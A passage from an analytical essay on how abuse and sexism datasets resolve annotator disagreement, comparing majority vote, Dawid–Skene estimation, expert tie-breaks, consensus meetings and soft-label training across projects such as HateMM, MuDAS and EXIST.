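Going from three annotators to five now adds less than one percentage point. If most annotators misread a post, a larger group is more likely to outvote the few who read it correctly. The expert still adds more than five points, so the case for adding a better-informed reader rather than more annotators is stronger when annotators make the same mistakes.

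The formula in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows how quickly extra votes lose their value. It gives the variance of the share of N annotators who are right: p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ), where p is each annotator's chance of being right and ρ is the correlation between two annotators' correctness. N correlated annotators therefore count as N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. The correlation in the hard-post example is 0.25, so three annotators count as two, five count as 2.5, and no group, however large, counts as more than four.

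Shared mistakes also make unanimous labels less trustworthy. In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) mention a project to mark names in text, in which annotators tended to miss the same difficult names and so agreed more than their accuracy justified. In a sexism dataset, all three annotators might similarly miss a coded insult, and that post would not reach an expert under any agreement threshold. Having an expert reread a random one in 20 of the unanimous posts would show how often this happens and would add about 0.03 readings per post.

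### When annotators differ in skill or strictness

Sheng and colleagues also calculated how often the majority is right when three annotators have different accuracies, p − d, p and p + d. The probability is −2p³ + 3p² + 2pd² − d². For annotators who are right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, the majority is right 90.2% of the time, barely better than the best annotator alone. For 65%, 80% and 95%, the majority is right 91% of the time, so a project that knew who its best annotator was would get better labels from that person alone, with a third of the readings.

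Annotators can also differ in how readily they say "sexist". Passonneau and Carpenter give an example from another labelling task, which works equally well for sexism. Suppose 20% of posts are sexist and three annotators vote as follows:

| Annotator | Says "sexist" for sexist posts | Says "sexist" for other posts | Vote on this post |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 40% | Sexist |
| B | 65% | 30% | Sexist |
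| C | 90% | 20% | Not sexist |

The probability that a post is sexist and gets these votes is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975. The probability that it is not sexist and gets them is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. The chance that the post is sexist is therefore 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or 11%, even though two of the three annotators said it was. C's vote outweighs the other two because C rarely misses a sexist post, while A and B often label harmless posts as sexist.

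Many real disagreements between annotators probably come from differences in how strict they are. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) uses HateXplain, a dataset whose annotators highlighted the words that justified their labels. In 73% of the pairs where one annotator chose "hateful" and the other "offensive", the words both highlighted made up at least 30% of the words either highlighted. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. This fits the idea that they saw the same evidence but had different standards for what counts as hateful. It isn't conclusive, because both annotators will probably highlight an obvious slur whatever they think the post means.

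### Estimating error rates without the right answers

The calculation for A, B and C needs their error rates, which a project doesn't normally know. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate such rates from the votes alone. Their problem was medical records in which several doctors had taken the same patient's history and nobody knew the true answers. Applied to sexism, the method works like this:

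1. Start with a rough guess for each post, such as the share of annotators who said "sexist".
2. Treat the guesses as true, and calculate how often each annotator says "sexist" for sexist posts and for other posts. Also calculate the share of posts that are sexist.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the chance that each post is sexist, as in the example above.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

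An annotator who often labels posts "sexist" when nobody else does gets a high estimated false-alarm rate, so their "sexist" votes count for less. The weighted votes give each post a probability of being sexist, so a project could send experts the most uncertain posts instead of every contested one.

Dawid–Skene can be much more accurate than majority vote when annotators differ in strictness. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation with 12 annotators and three labels per item. When annotators' error rates depended on the true answer, majority vote was right 79.4% of the time and Dawid–Skene 88.1%. A weighted vote that gave each annotator a single reliability score did no better than majority vote, because one score can't represent an annotator who often mislabels sexist items but rarely mislabels non-sexist ones.

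Passonneau and Carpenter tested the model on labels from 228 crowdworkers, who chose the meaning of a word in a sentence. They collected up to 25 labels per sentence, at $0.33 per finished label. An earlier project had paid trained students $0.70 per finished label, mostly with one student per sentence. The model gave most labels a probability of at least 99%, including those for many words on which the students had often disagreed. The crowd labels were cheaper but required far more reading. Collecting 25 labels for each of 20,000 posts like those in EDOS would take 500,000 readings, including 120,000 of sexist posts.

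The model has several weaknesses:

- **Shared mistakes.** Dawid–Skene assumes that annotators err independently once the true label is fixed. In the hard-post example, annotators disagree on 36% of posts. A simple version of the model, with one error rate for everyone, would infer that they were right 86% of the time and that 0.4% of unanimous labels were wrong. The true figures are 80% and 6.9%.
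- **Too little data.** For a question with L possible answers, the full model estimates L(L − 1) error rates per annotator, and *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) warns that it often overfits small datasets. With the 11 types of sexism in EDOS, that would be 110 rates per annotator. Each annotator read only about 14 of the 91 backhanded compliments, which is very little for estimating the ten ways of mislabelling one.
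- **A mistaken majority.** The model has no outside source of truth. If most annotators consistently misapply a guideline, it will treat them as accurate and the few who apply it correctly as unreliable.

Later models deal with some of these problems. GLAD, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes, estimates each item's difficulty as well as each annotator's ability. *CROWDLAB* (2022) describes versions that count a classifier as an extra annotator. The classifier adds a vote without exposing another person to the post, but it may repeat the annotators' mistakes if it was trained on their labels.

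Other models estimate how correlated voters' errors are. The one in *Exploiting Worker Correlation for Label Aggregation in Crowdsourcing* (Li, Rubinstein and Cohn, 2019) had the highest average accuracy of ten methods across 17 real datasets. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) combined six language models' votes on whether comments were toxic. Majority vote was right 69% of the time, a weighted vote 72%, and the paper's model of shared errors 79%. But a comment counted as toxic if at least half of its human annotators had said so. The test therefore measured how well each method predicted a human vote, and wouldn't have revealed any errors the annotators shared.

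### Experts who see the votes

The calculation also assumed that experts judge independently even when they can see the votes. There is good evidence against this from breast cancer screening, where two specialists read each X-ray and a further review settles disagreements. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analysed records for 1.1 million women in England. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman for more tests after her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they couldn't. When the first reader didn't want to recall a woman, hiding the decision made almost no difference.

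The study was observational, so other differences between screening centres may explain part of the gap, and reading medical images is a different task from judging whether a post is sexist. Still, if an expert simply followed the majority on a quarter of contested posts, the gain from review in the basic calculation would fall from 4.8 points to 3.6, and the expert would read just as much abuse. Hiding the votes until the expert has answered would prevent this without losing any information, since the project can still combine the expert's answer with the votes afterwards.

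### What "right" means

All these percentages depend on each post having a right label. Under prescriptive annotation, the right label is the one the guideline writers would choose after careful thought. Accuracy then means applying their rule as they intended.

Rahman and colleagues checked annotators' answers for consistency, which doesn't require knowing the right label. Before judging whether a tweet was hateful, annotators said whether its language was derogatory or incited violence, and whether it targeted a group of people. The final judgement matched the earlier answers for 94.5% of tweets, and the team discarded the other 274. This check catches carelessness and confusion, but an annotator who misunderstands a guideline can still answer consistently.

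Under descriptive annotation, there are no mistakes for an expert to correct, so the break-even rule doesn't apply. The aim is to estimate how opinion divides, and three people are too few for that. If 40% of people would call the flowers comment sexist, the share among three random annotators would typically be off by about 28 percentage points. Reducing that error to 10 points takes 24 annotators, so eight times as many people have to read each post.

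## How other projects settle disagreements

In EDOS, an expert who may not have spoken to the annotators decided the label for each contested post. Other projects use tie-breakers, hold weekly meetings or leave the disagreement in the data. The choice affects who can overrule whom, and how many times people have to read an abusive post after the first round of labelling.

### An expert breaks the tie

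*HateMM* (Das, Raj and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset of 1,083 videos, about 43 hours in total, from BitChute, a lightly moderated site popular with far-right users. Two of four computer science undergraduates labelled each video. If they disagreed about whether it was hateful, one of two PhD students also labelled it, and that label was final.

Having PhD students break ties doesn't take much expert time. The undergraduates' kappa was 0.625. If each of them called about 40% of the videos hateful, as in the final dataset, they agreed on roughly 82%. That leaves about 195 videos for the PhD students, or just under eight hours of footage. The undergraduates took about twice a video's running time to label it, so at the same pace the PhD students would have needed around 16 hours.

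Das and colleagues don't say whether the PhD students could see the earlier answers, but this matters less than in EDOS. Only two undergraduates answered the yes/no question for each video, so when they disagreed there was no majority to follow. A PhD student might still side with whichever undergraduate had the better reputation.

The same two PhD students had also set the answers for 30 practice videos and gone through the undergraduates' mistakes with them. If the PhD students had a blind spot, they could have passed it on in training, and neither the first round nor the tie-break would have exposed it. The team did at least base its definition of hate on an outside source, YouTube's policy.

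### Annotators talk until they agree

For *An Expert Annotated Dataset for the Detection of Online Misogyny* (Guest, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021), six trained annotators labelled about 6,400 Reddit posts and comments, with two or three reading each one. Annotators counted as agreeing only if they chose the same categories and subcategories and highlighted the same words, which is an unusually strict threshold. Any difference sent the entry to a weekly meeting, where they discussed it until they reached a consensus. A PhD researcher who had developed the labelling scheme ran the meetings and made sure the final labels fitted it.

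In *Introducing CAD*, Vidgen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) used a similar process for the Contextual Abuse Dataset, which has 26,550 Reddit entries covering several kinds of abuse. After four weeks of training, two annotators labelled each entry and discussed every disagreement with an expert. At the end, the expert reviewed all the entries in one go, because the guidelines and the annotators' understanding of them had changed during the project. This should catch early labels that no longer fit the guidelines, but it also meant that one person read every abusive entry in the dataset.

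The best argument for discussing disagreements is that one annotator may know something the others don't. Vidgen and colleagues give the example of "orange man bad", which looks like an attack on Donald Trump but actually mocks his critics. Two annotators who don't know the joke would outvote one who does, but in a meeting that person can explain it. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *SWSR*, found a similar gap in a pilot on Chinese social media comments, where some annotators didn't realise that "marriage donkey" is an insult aimed at married women. After discussing such a term, all the annotators can recognise it in later posts, whereas they learn from an expert's ruling only if someone tells them about it.

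Zeinert, Inie and Derczynski (2021), in *Annotating Online Misogyny*, added a step before the meeting for a Danish dataset of about 27,900 social media posts. Annotators first reviewed, on their own, any of their labels that others had disagreed with. The researchers report that this resolved 75% of disagreements, and the group dealt with the rest under an outside facilitator with a background in ethnography. Many of the disagreements resolved in the first step were presumably slips or misreadings, in which case asking annotators to check their own work first saves a lot of meeting time. But some annotators may have given way because they knew a colleague disagreed, and it isn't possible to tell from the figures how often this happened.

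The meetings also produced rules. For example, people often repost a quotation without showing whether they support it, and the Danish team agreed to label such posts as not abusive. This makes the labels more consistent, but posts that spread abuse by quoting it are not labelled abusive.

After the first 7,000 posts, Zeinert and colleagues had two annotators label only 15% of posts and one annotator label each of the rest. From those figures, I estimate that about 17,800 posts, nearly two-thirds of the dataset, had a single annotator.

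This took roughly half as many readings as having three people read every post. However, only one person read each of those 17,800 posts, so the team could not tell which ones annotators would have disagreed about.

### Researchers refine the definitions and remove outliers

In *Directed Social Regard*, the 2026 project that hired four temporary workers, annotators scored how each of 1,838 texts treated the people and topics it mentioned. They used scales from −1 to 1 rather than yes/no labels. One scale ran from strong opposition to strong support. The annotators and researchers met in group sessions to refine the definitions and work through difficult cases, much as Zhang and colleagues did after their first two batches.

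At least two annotators scored each text. The researchers removed scores that went against the instructions, reviewed the ones that differed most from the others, and averaged what was left.

Removing a single score can change the average a lot. Suppose three annotators score a text's attitude to feminists as 0.8, 0.6 and −0.7. The average is 0.23, which is mildly supportive. If a reviewer removes the −0.7 as a mistake, the average becomes 0.70. That is an improvement if the third annotator moved the slider the wrong way, but not if the text was sarcastic and only the third annotator noticed.

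The project's Krippendorff's alpha was 0.87, which is very high for this kind of work. But the researchers calculated it after removing the scores that differed most from the rest. This almost always raises agreement, so the alpha doesn't show how well the four annotators agreed before that.

### Nobody decides, or the contested posts go

For *Misogyny classification of German newspaper forum comments*, Petrak and Krenn (2022) worked with an Austrian newspaper whose readers post 20,000 to 50,000 comments a day. Eight people, seven of them experienced moderators, labelled 6,600 comments from 0 (no misogyny) to 4 (extreme). The guidelines reflected the moderators' daily work and the newspaper's editorial approach rather than a general definition of misogyny.

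All eight annotators labelled the first 100 comments and discussed the ones they disagreed on most. After that, three people labelled each comment and nobody adjudicated. Petrak and Krenn chose not to assign final labels, because they thought it wrong to assume that every comment has a single correct label.

The researchers still needed one label per comment to train a classifier, so they tried taking either the most common label or the highest label that any annotator had given. The second rule makes sense for a tool that flags comments for moderators to check, where a false alarm takes up a few seconds, but it would be a bad rule for software that deletes comments automatically. Researchers who keep every annotator's answer can choose the rule later, when they know how people will use the classifier.

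Some projects instead discard contested posts, including a few in Wang and colleagues' survey. This is risky. In the earlier example, where a fifth of the posts are hard and each annotator gets only 40% of those right, keeping only unanimous posts removes 36% of the dataset and reduces the share of hard posts from 20% to about 9%.

Discarding the posts that annotators disagree on leaves hard posts that are mostly mislabelled. If each of three annotators independently labels a hard post correctly 40% of the time, all three are right 6.4% of the time (0.4³) and all three are wrong 21.6% of the time (0.6³), so 77% of the hard posts they agree on have the wrong label. A classifier tested on this dataset will also look better than it is, as Leonardelli and Casula's would have if they had tested it only on unanimous EDOS posts. Discarding a post also doesn't spare the annotators, who have already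 read it.

### Comparing the procedures

| Project | People per post | What triggers a review | Who decides | Do they see earlier labels? | Agreement | Individual labels released? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues | 2 | Different labels | A PhD student | Not stated | Kappa 0.63 | Unclear |
| Guest and colleagues | 2 or 3 | Any difference, even in highlighting | Annotators, with the scheme's developer | Yes | Kappa 0.48 | Yes |
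| Vidgen and colleagues | 2 | Any disagreement | Annotators with an expert, who later reviews everything | Yes | Kappa 0.58 | Unclear |
| Zeinert and colleagues | 2 or 3, later mostly 1 | Different labels, or a flag from an annotator | Annotators, with an outside facilitator | Yes | Kappa 0.54 for misogyny | Unclear |
| *Directed Social Regard* | At least 2 | Scores far from the others | Researchers | Yes | Alpha 0.87, after filtering | Unclear |
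| Petrak and Krenn | 3 | None after the first 100 comments | Nobody | Does not apply | Alpha 0.60 for yes/no | Not at publication |

The agreement column can't show which procedure is best, because kappa depends partly on how common each label is. Guest and colleagues' kappa is lower than Das and colleagues', but only 8% of Guest and colleagues' entries were misogynistic, while 40% of Das and colleagues' videos were hateful. If annotators used each label about as often as it appears in the final data, Guest and colleagues' kappa of 0.48 means their annotators agreed on about 92% of entries, compared with 82% for the videos. The same calculation gives 82% for the Austrian newspaper, which matches the figure Petrak and Krenn report.

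Agreement between annotators is also weak evidence of whether the final decisions were good. Finding out would require running two procedures on the same posts and asking a separate panel to check the results, which none of these six projects did.

A contested video in HateMM was viewed three times, while a contested entry in the Contextual Abuse Dataset was read about six times: twice for the original labels, three times when the annotators discussed it with the expert, and once in the final review. Meetings may well produce better labels, but they roughly double the exposure for each contested post.

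### What makes someone an expert

All of these projects relied on people with some claim to expertise, but of very different kinds. Guest and colleagues called their annotators experts because the annotators had been trained to identify misogyny for the project. Das and colleagues' experts were PhD students who had worked with harmful content before, and Petrak and Krenn's were moderators. Vidgen and Derczynski complain that many papers mention "an expert" without saying what the person is an expert in.

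Training in the guidelines teaches annotators to apply the project's rules as intended. A prescriptive project mostly needs this, but the training won't help annotators recognise unfamiliar slang or notice a bad rule.

Vidgen and Derczynski expect researchers who study prejudice to label better than specialists in language technology. They worry that the technology specialists might unconsciously label according to what software can detect. If classifiers are bad at humour, for example, a specialist might fail to label a humorous insult as abusive. The undergraduates who labelled HateMM all studied computer science, so the worry could apply to them, although there is no evidence that they labelled this way.

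Moderators know what a platform removes in practice. But Vidgen and Derczynski suspect that they set too high a threshold for abuse and miss subtle cases, because their job is to decide what to remove. A scale with a "mild" option, like the one Petrak and Krenn used, may reduce that problem. Their annotators still applied different standards despite their shared experience. In 17% of the pairs of answers to the same comment, one person saw misogyny and the other didn't. When both saw it, they chose the same severity level, out of four, only about 41% of the time.

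People who have been targets of abuse may recognise coded insults that others miss. None of the 63 datasets in Vidgen and Derczynski's review systematically recorded whether annotators had this experience, so it's hard to know how much difference it makes. Commitment to fighting abuse doesn't prevent bias by itself. Later researchers found substantial racial bias in one widely used dataset that relied on feminists and anti-racist activists.

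The right expert depends on why the annotators disagreed. If a rule is unclear, the person who wrote it can say what it was meant to cover. If the problem is an unfamiliar insult, someone from a community that uses it or is targeted by it will know more than the rule's author. If two people understand a comment the same way but disagree about how bad it is, it isn't obvious that any of these qualifications should give one of them the final say.

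### Trained teams and crowds

Vidgen and Derczynski think researchers should have to justify crowdsourcing each time they use it. They argue that crowdsourcing trades quality for a large number of opinions, so a project that collects only three crowd labels per post gets neither. Checking the work of so many people is also hard, and paying them fairly can cost about as much as a trained team. Zeinert and colleagues add that a small team has time to debate and improve the guidelines.

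The evidence is mixed. Both papers cite work by Zeerak Waseem that compared amateur and expert labels. Vidgen and Derczynski quote the finding that classifiers trained on expert labels did better. Zeinert and colleagues cite the finding that amateurs' labels were competitive with experts' when several amateurs agreed. These findings are compatible if amateurs do well on clear posts and badly on difficult ones. In that case, a crowd could label everything first and a trained team could review the posts the crowd disagreed on, though the team would never see posts the crowd unanimously mislabelled.

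The main objection to small teams is that their members may share a viewpoint. Vidgen and Derczynski accept this, and warn that a uniform group won't know all the slang and coded meanings used in abuse. Zeinert and colleagues recruited people of different ages, occupations and dialects, but acknowledge that seven annotators couldn't be as varied as a crowd.

The people who recommend trained teams also tend to build datasets with them. Vidgen co-authored both the Guest dataset and the Contextual Abuse Dataset, and Derczynski co-authored the Danish one. They know the work at first hand, but the three datasets come from too small a circle to count as independent support for the method.

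### When the person running the meeting wrote the rules

Meetings to settle disagreements can change labels substantially. In Guest and colleagues' project, annotators originally applied the label "counter speech", meaning replies that challenge earlier misogyny, 188 times to 149 different entries, but only 10 cases remained after the meetings.

At least 110 of the 149 entries got the counter speech label only once, since there were only 39 more labels than entries, and one annotator applied 39% of all the counter speech labels. A majority vote would also have removed many of these single labels. But no entry had more than three annotators, so the 39 extra labels must have been spread over at least 20 entries. Unless some annotators applied the label twice to the same entry, at least 10 entries lost a label that two or more people had independently chosen.

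Guest and colleagues' explanation is that annotators needed time to learn the difference between supporting women and actually answering a misogynistic comment. That is plausible, since annotators used the label less and less over the first few weeks. But the same decline could also have occurred because annotators found it hard to argue about the definition with the person running the meetings, who had developed it.

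None of the projects measured this kind of deference. The closest evidence is the breast-screening study, where seeing the first reader's decision seemed to sway the second reader. The pressure to defer could be stronger in a meeting, where the senior person is present and anyone who holds out prolongs the meeting for everyone else.

An outside facilitator, like the one in the Danish project, removes part of the problem but may be less able to say what a rule was meant to cover. Annotators could also hear the arguments and then answer again in private. If the private answers match the consensus, the discussion probably persuaded people. If they don't, the post is still contested, and the project can record it that way.

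## Who disagrees, and what a single label removes

Some annotators will still disagree after a good discussion, and whether an expert should overrule them depends partly on why they disagree. The expert is correcting mistakes if the annotators in the minority were careless, but is taking a side in a dispute if they read the post attentively and have a different standard for sexism. The people on that side may mostly belong to one group. Datasets that keep every annotator's answer let researchers check, at least roughly, how common each case is.

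### Strict and lenient annotators

For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Alaa Bazaid and Arkaitz Zubiaga built MuDAS, a dataset of 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. For each dialect, they hired three native speakers, two men and one woman, who each labelled every comment in that dialect. The annotators worked from a written definition of sexism with examples of eight types, as in prescriptive annotation. But the researchers wanted to capture how people in each community judge sexism, which is closer to descriptive annotation. As a result, it isn't always clear whether a disagreement is a mistake or a difference of opinion.

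| | Saudi | Egyptian | Moroccan | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | 2,257 | 2,149 | 2,325 | 6,731 |
| Contested | 37.8% | 29.5% | 34.8% | 34.1% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Share each annotator called sexist | 37–49% | 32–36% | 33–55% | 32–55% |

The range of 32% to 55% across all nine annotators is a little misleading, because annotators of different dialects read different comments. The three Moroccan annotators are a fairer comparison because they all read the same 2,325 comments. One labelled 33% of the comments sexist, and another labelled 55%.

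Carelessness is an unlikely explanation for the disagreement. Bazaid and Zubiaga hid 450 comments with clear answers among the rest, and annotators got 98.3% of them right on average. The least accurate annotator got 95.3%. Bazaid and Zubiaga also repeated 96 comments from earlier batches, and annotators gave the same answer as before 93.4% of the time on average.

The repeated comments give a rough estimate of how much disagreement comes from slips. Annotators changed 6.6% of their answers on these comments. If slips were random and equally likely on every comment, that would mean a slip in about 3.4% of readings. Three annotators who made only those slips would disagree on about 10% of comments, compared with the actual 34%. Slips could cause more disagreement than this estimate suggests, because annotators may have remembered some earlier answers, but they would have to cause more than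 three times as much to explain all of it.

Different thresholds fit the evidence better, as they did for the HateXplain annotators who highlighted the same words but chose different labels. Annotators with different thresholds would agree on clear cases and disagree on borderline ones. Two Moroccan annotators whose rates differ by 22 percentage points must disagree on at least 22% of the comments, even if they rank all the comments in the same order. This difference alone could account for nearly two-thirds of the contested Moroccan comments.

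This doesn't prove that all the thresholds were legitimate. The hidden comments were clear cases, as Bazaid and Zubiaga point out, so they don't test where an annotator draws the line. Someone who had misunderstood a guideline could also get the clear cases right and still repeat the same mistake.

### Do the differences follow gender and age?

If strictness depended on gender or age, a project could deal with it by choosing a balanced panel. The organisers of EXIST, a yearly competition on detecting sexism, tried this. In *Overview of EXIST 2023*, Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues (2023) report that six crowdworkers labelled each of 10,034 English and Spanish tweets. The organisers selected workers by gender and by three age bands, which makes six combinations, presumably one for each worker.

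With six annotators, four have to agree for a majority. Only 8,805 tweets have a majority label, so the annotators must have split three against three on the other 1,229 (12%). Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues (2025) explain in *Overview of EXIST 2025* that the competition leaves out these ties, which are the most divisive tweets, when it scores classifiers against majority labels.

A panel of three would have hidden the ties. If the organisers had asked a random three of the six people about a tied tweet, they would have got a majority label every time, and one time in ten all three would have agreed. In those cases, a 3-of-3 agreement threshold would have accepted the label without review.

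*Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 348 people who labelled the English training tweets each called between 10.5% and 93% of their tweets sexist, with an average of 42%. Each person labelled only about 57 tweets, and different panels saw different tweets, so chance explains some of the spread. But chance alone would usually put a person of average strictness between about 29% and 55%.

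Mohammadi and colleagues then sorted the annotators by how they labelled. The most lenient group had 75 people, who called 22% of tweets sexist on average. A middle group of 224 people averaged 44%, and the strictest 49 people averaged 64%. The researchers found no significant link between these groups and gender, age, ethnicity, education or country. They also cite their earlier finding that demographic attributes explain roughly 8% of the variation in sexism labels. A panel balanced by gender and age can therefore still consist mostly of strict or mostly of lenient annotators.

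Some of the apparent difference in strictness may come from how annotators understood an unusual rule in EXIST. They had to answer "yes" if a tweet was sexist, described a sexist situation or criticised sexism, so the correct answer for a tweet complaining that women still earn 25% less than men was "yes". Someone who skimmed the instructions might easily answer "no".

The 2025 competition added TikTok videos, which eight trained students labelled in pairs of one man and one woman. This balances each pair by gender, but if the two disagree, there is no way to tell whether gender or some other difference between them is the reason. For 2026, EXIST is combining labels with recordings of brain activity, heart rate and eye movements from people who view potentially sexist content. The recordings might show reactions that a yes/no answer misses, but collecting them requires people to view more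 of the material.

### Do they follow beliefs?

Early research on who labels abuse, such as Zeerak Waseem's 2016 study, compared amateurs with experts. Later researchers asked about annotators' beliefs. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues, 2023) summarises a 2022 study by Sap and colleagues. Annotators who were conservative or scored higher on racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate African American English as toxic. This is the strongest example here of disagreement that follows belief, because a general tendency to be strict or lenient can't explain differences that go in opposite directions for two kinds of text.

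To study sexism, Hettiachchi and colleagues asked 109 American crowdworkers to label tweets sent to seven public figures, then fill in questionnaires about their personality, morals and attitudes to women. Each worker first gave yes/no answers for 15 tweets, then chose between five kinds of hate speech and "not hate speech" for another 15. The researchers measured how often each worker agreed on whether a tweet was hateful with the label set by the team's expert, who had reviewed two other authors' answers.

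| | Left-leaning (39) | Centre (23) | Right-leaning (47) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called hateful, yes/no task | 28.9% | not given | 41.5% |
| Called hateful, category task | 45.4% | 62.1% | 68.1% |
| Matched the expert, yes/no task | 70.3% | 57.5% | 62.6% |
| Matched the expert, category task | 68.7% | 52.5% | 53.6% |

Left-leaning workers matched the expert more often. They also called fewer tweets hateful, which is the opposite of what one would expect if conservatives were simply more tolerant of sexist posts. Workers who scored higher on benevolent sexism, such as the belief that women need men's protection, called more tweets hateful (a correlation of 0.48) and matched the expert less often (−0.47). The correlations for hostile sexism were much weaker.

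I would be wary of treating these results as political disagreement about sexism. The expert labelled 64% of the tweets "not hateful", so a worker who always gave that answer would have matched the expert about as often as the average worker did in the yes/no task. Workers who said "hateful" less often had an advantage in matching the expert. If left-leaning and right-leaning workers had assigned labels at random, at the rates in the table, the left-leaning workers would still have scored about 3.6 points higher, which is nearly half of the actual 7.7-point gap.

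Inattention could explain some of the rest. In the category task, five of the six options were kinds of hate speech, so a worker clicking at random would have called 83% of tweets hateful. The researchers removed nine people who failed an attention check, but two check questions won't catch everyone. If careless workers also answered the questionnaires carelessly, this could produce correlations that have little to do with anyone's beliefs.

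The number of categories also seems to have changed how readily workers called a tweet hateful. In the yes/no task, they flagged 50% of the tweets the expert considered hateful and 28% of the others. In the category task, they flagged 75% and 50%. They caught more hate speech mostly because they flagged more tweets of both kinds. Workers always did the category task second and with more detailed instructions, so the study can't separate the effect of the categories from the effects of order and instructions.

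*Revisiting Annotation of Online Gender-Based Violence* reports a conflicting result. In a pilot, crowdworkers relabelled part of a widely used dataset and answered two established surveys of social attitudes. The pilot found no correlation between their attitudes and their answers about sexism. A pilot can easily miss a modest effect, but two studies that disagree are a weak basis for screening annotators by attitude.

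### Whose opinion is a crowdworker giving?

Hettiachchi and colleagues also interviewed nine other workers and watched them label tweets. Most put the instructions ahead of their own views, because a client can refuse to pay for work that looks wrong. One worker said they didn't always agree with a client's definition of hate speech, "but uh, you follow the rules". Another said that clients "are not looking for my opinion".

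Not everyone worked this way. One experienced worker expected clients to want his judgement and said his standing on the platform gave him room to have his own position. Another said his mood could change his answers, and that he might choose "not hate speech" on a day when he was tired of how sensitive everyone was.

These interviews raise a problem for descriptive projects, which ask workers for their opinions but may get guesses about what the client wants. Those guesses could be more alike than the workers' opinions, in which case the soft label would understate how much people disagree. Telling workers that their answers won't affect their pay might help, but only if they believe it. Nine interviews are too few to show how common the problem is.

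### Training on the votes instead of the winner

A team that keeps individual answers can train a classifier in several ways. Bazaid and Zubiaga compared three on MuDAS, using two Arabic language models called MARBERT and AraBERT. Suppose two of three annotators call a comment sexist:

- With majority labels, the model learns that the comment is sexist.
- With soft labels, it learns that the comment is two-thirds sexist.
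- With one prediction per annotator, it learns three separate answers, and tries to predict how each person would label a new comment.

They scored each model in two ways. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "sexist" and "not sexist", measured against the majority label. The other score is how far the model's prediction was from the actual share of "sexist" votes. These are averages for the two models across the three dialects:

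| Trained on | Macro-F1 | Average error in the share of "sexist" votes |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.751 | 25.4 percentage points |
| Soft labels | 0.751 | 24.3 points |
| Individual answers | 0.755 | 23.5 points |

Keeping the disagreement through soft labels did not lower Macro-F1, but it barely improved the predicted shares on average. Soft labels brought predictions closer to the annotators on contested comments in seven of eight comparisons, but moved them further away on unanimous comments in six of the eight.

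An invented example shows how both can happen. A model that used to predict a 95% chance of "sexist" for both plainly sexist and contested comments now predicts 80% for both. For a comment that two of three annotators called sexist, its error falls from 28 points to 13. For a comment that all three called sexist, its error rises from 5 points to 20. The model's predictions are less confident overall, but they still don't separate contested comments from plainly sexist ones.

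Bazaid and Zubiaga measured how often a model was less certain about a contested comment than about a unanimous one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best of their Arabic models was right 67% of the time, and a simple program that only looked at which words appeared was right 59% to 60% of the time. These models aren't good enough to pick out contested posts in advance. If they were, a project could reduce annotators' exposure by giving only those posts to several people and every other post to one.

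In a series of competitions called Learning with Disagreements, research teams predict either the spread of votes or each annotator's answer. The 2023 edition covered misogyny and hate speech. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 edition, which covered irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and whether one statement follows from another. The 2025 edition is therefore only indirect evidence about abuse.

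The winning team gave a language model examples of each annotator's past answers, which improved its predictions a lot. Information about age, gender and similar traits made almost no difference, though another team found that nationality and ethnicity did help its smaller model. The winning team's result fits Mohammadi and colleagues' finding on sexism that an annotator's past labels are usually a better guide than their demographic traits.

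Systems predict individual annotators' answers much better when there are few annotators than when there are many. The irony dataset had 506 annotators, and the best system got 28.9% of their individual answers wrong, compared with 31.6% for always giving the most common answer. On the dataset about whether one statement follows from another, which had only four annotators, the best system got 12.4% wrong, compared with 34.5% for that approach. Those four had also written explanations that the system could use, so the number of annotators is only part of the reason.

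Learning how each annotator judges sexism requires many labels per person, which conflicts with limiting exposure. In MuDAS, each annotator read about 2,550 comments, which gives a model plenty to learn from but exposes one person to a lot of sexism. In EXIST, each person read about 57 tweets on average, which keeps exposure low but provides little evidence of how a particular person judges sexism.

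Grouping similar annotators is a possible compromise, and Mohammadi and colleagues trained one model for each of their three groups. When they trained the models further to favour their own group's answers on tweets that divided the groups, the models exaggerated their groups' tendencies. Members of the lenient group called about 22% of tweets sexist, but their model labelled only 1.5% that way. Members of the strict group averaged 64%, and their model labelled 95.3% as sexist. Adding tweets on which the groups agreed fixed most of this. Without them, a model presented as a group's view may exaggerate what the group thinks.

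### Similar scores, opposite mistakes

Majority labels can also hide large differences between classifiers. Bazaid and Zubiaga gave OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Terra their definition of sexism and a few examples, and compared it with the Arabic models they had trained on majority labels. Across all three dialects, it had a Macro-F1 of 0.80 and AraBERT had 0.77, so the two look almost interchangeable on that measure.

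| | GPT-5.6 Terra | The two trained Arabic models |
|---|---|---|
| Share of errors that were false alarms | 71–86% | 42–58% |
| Missed comments that all three annotators called sexist | 3–11% | 12–26% |
| Most often wrong on | Comments with one "sexist" vote | Comments with two "sexist" votes |

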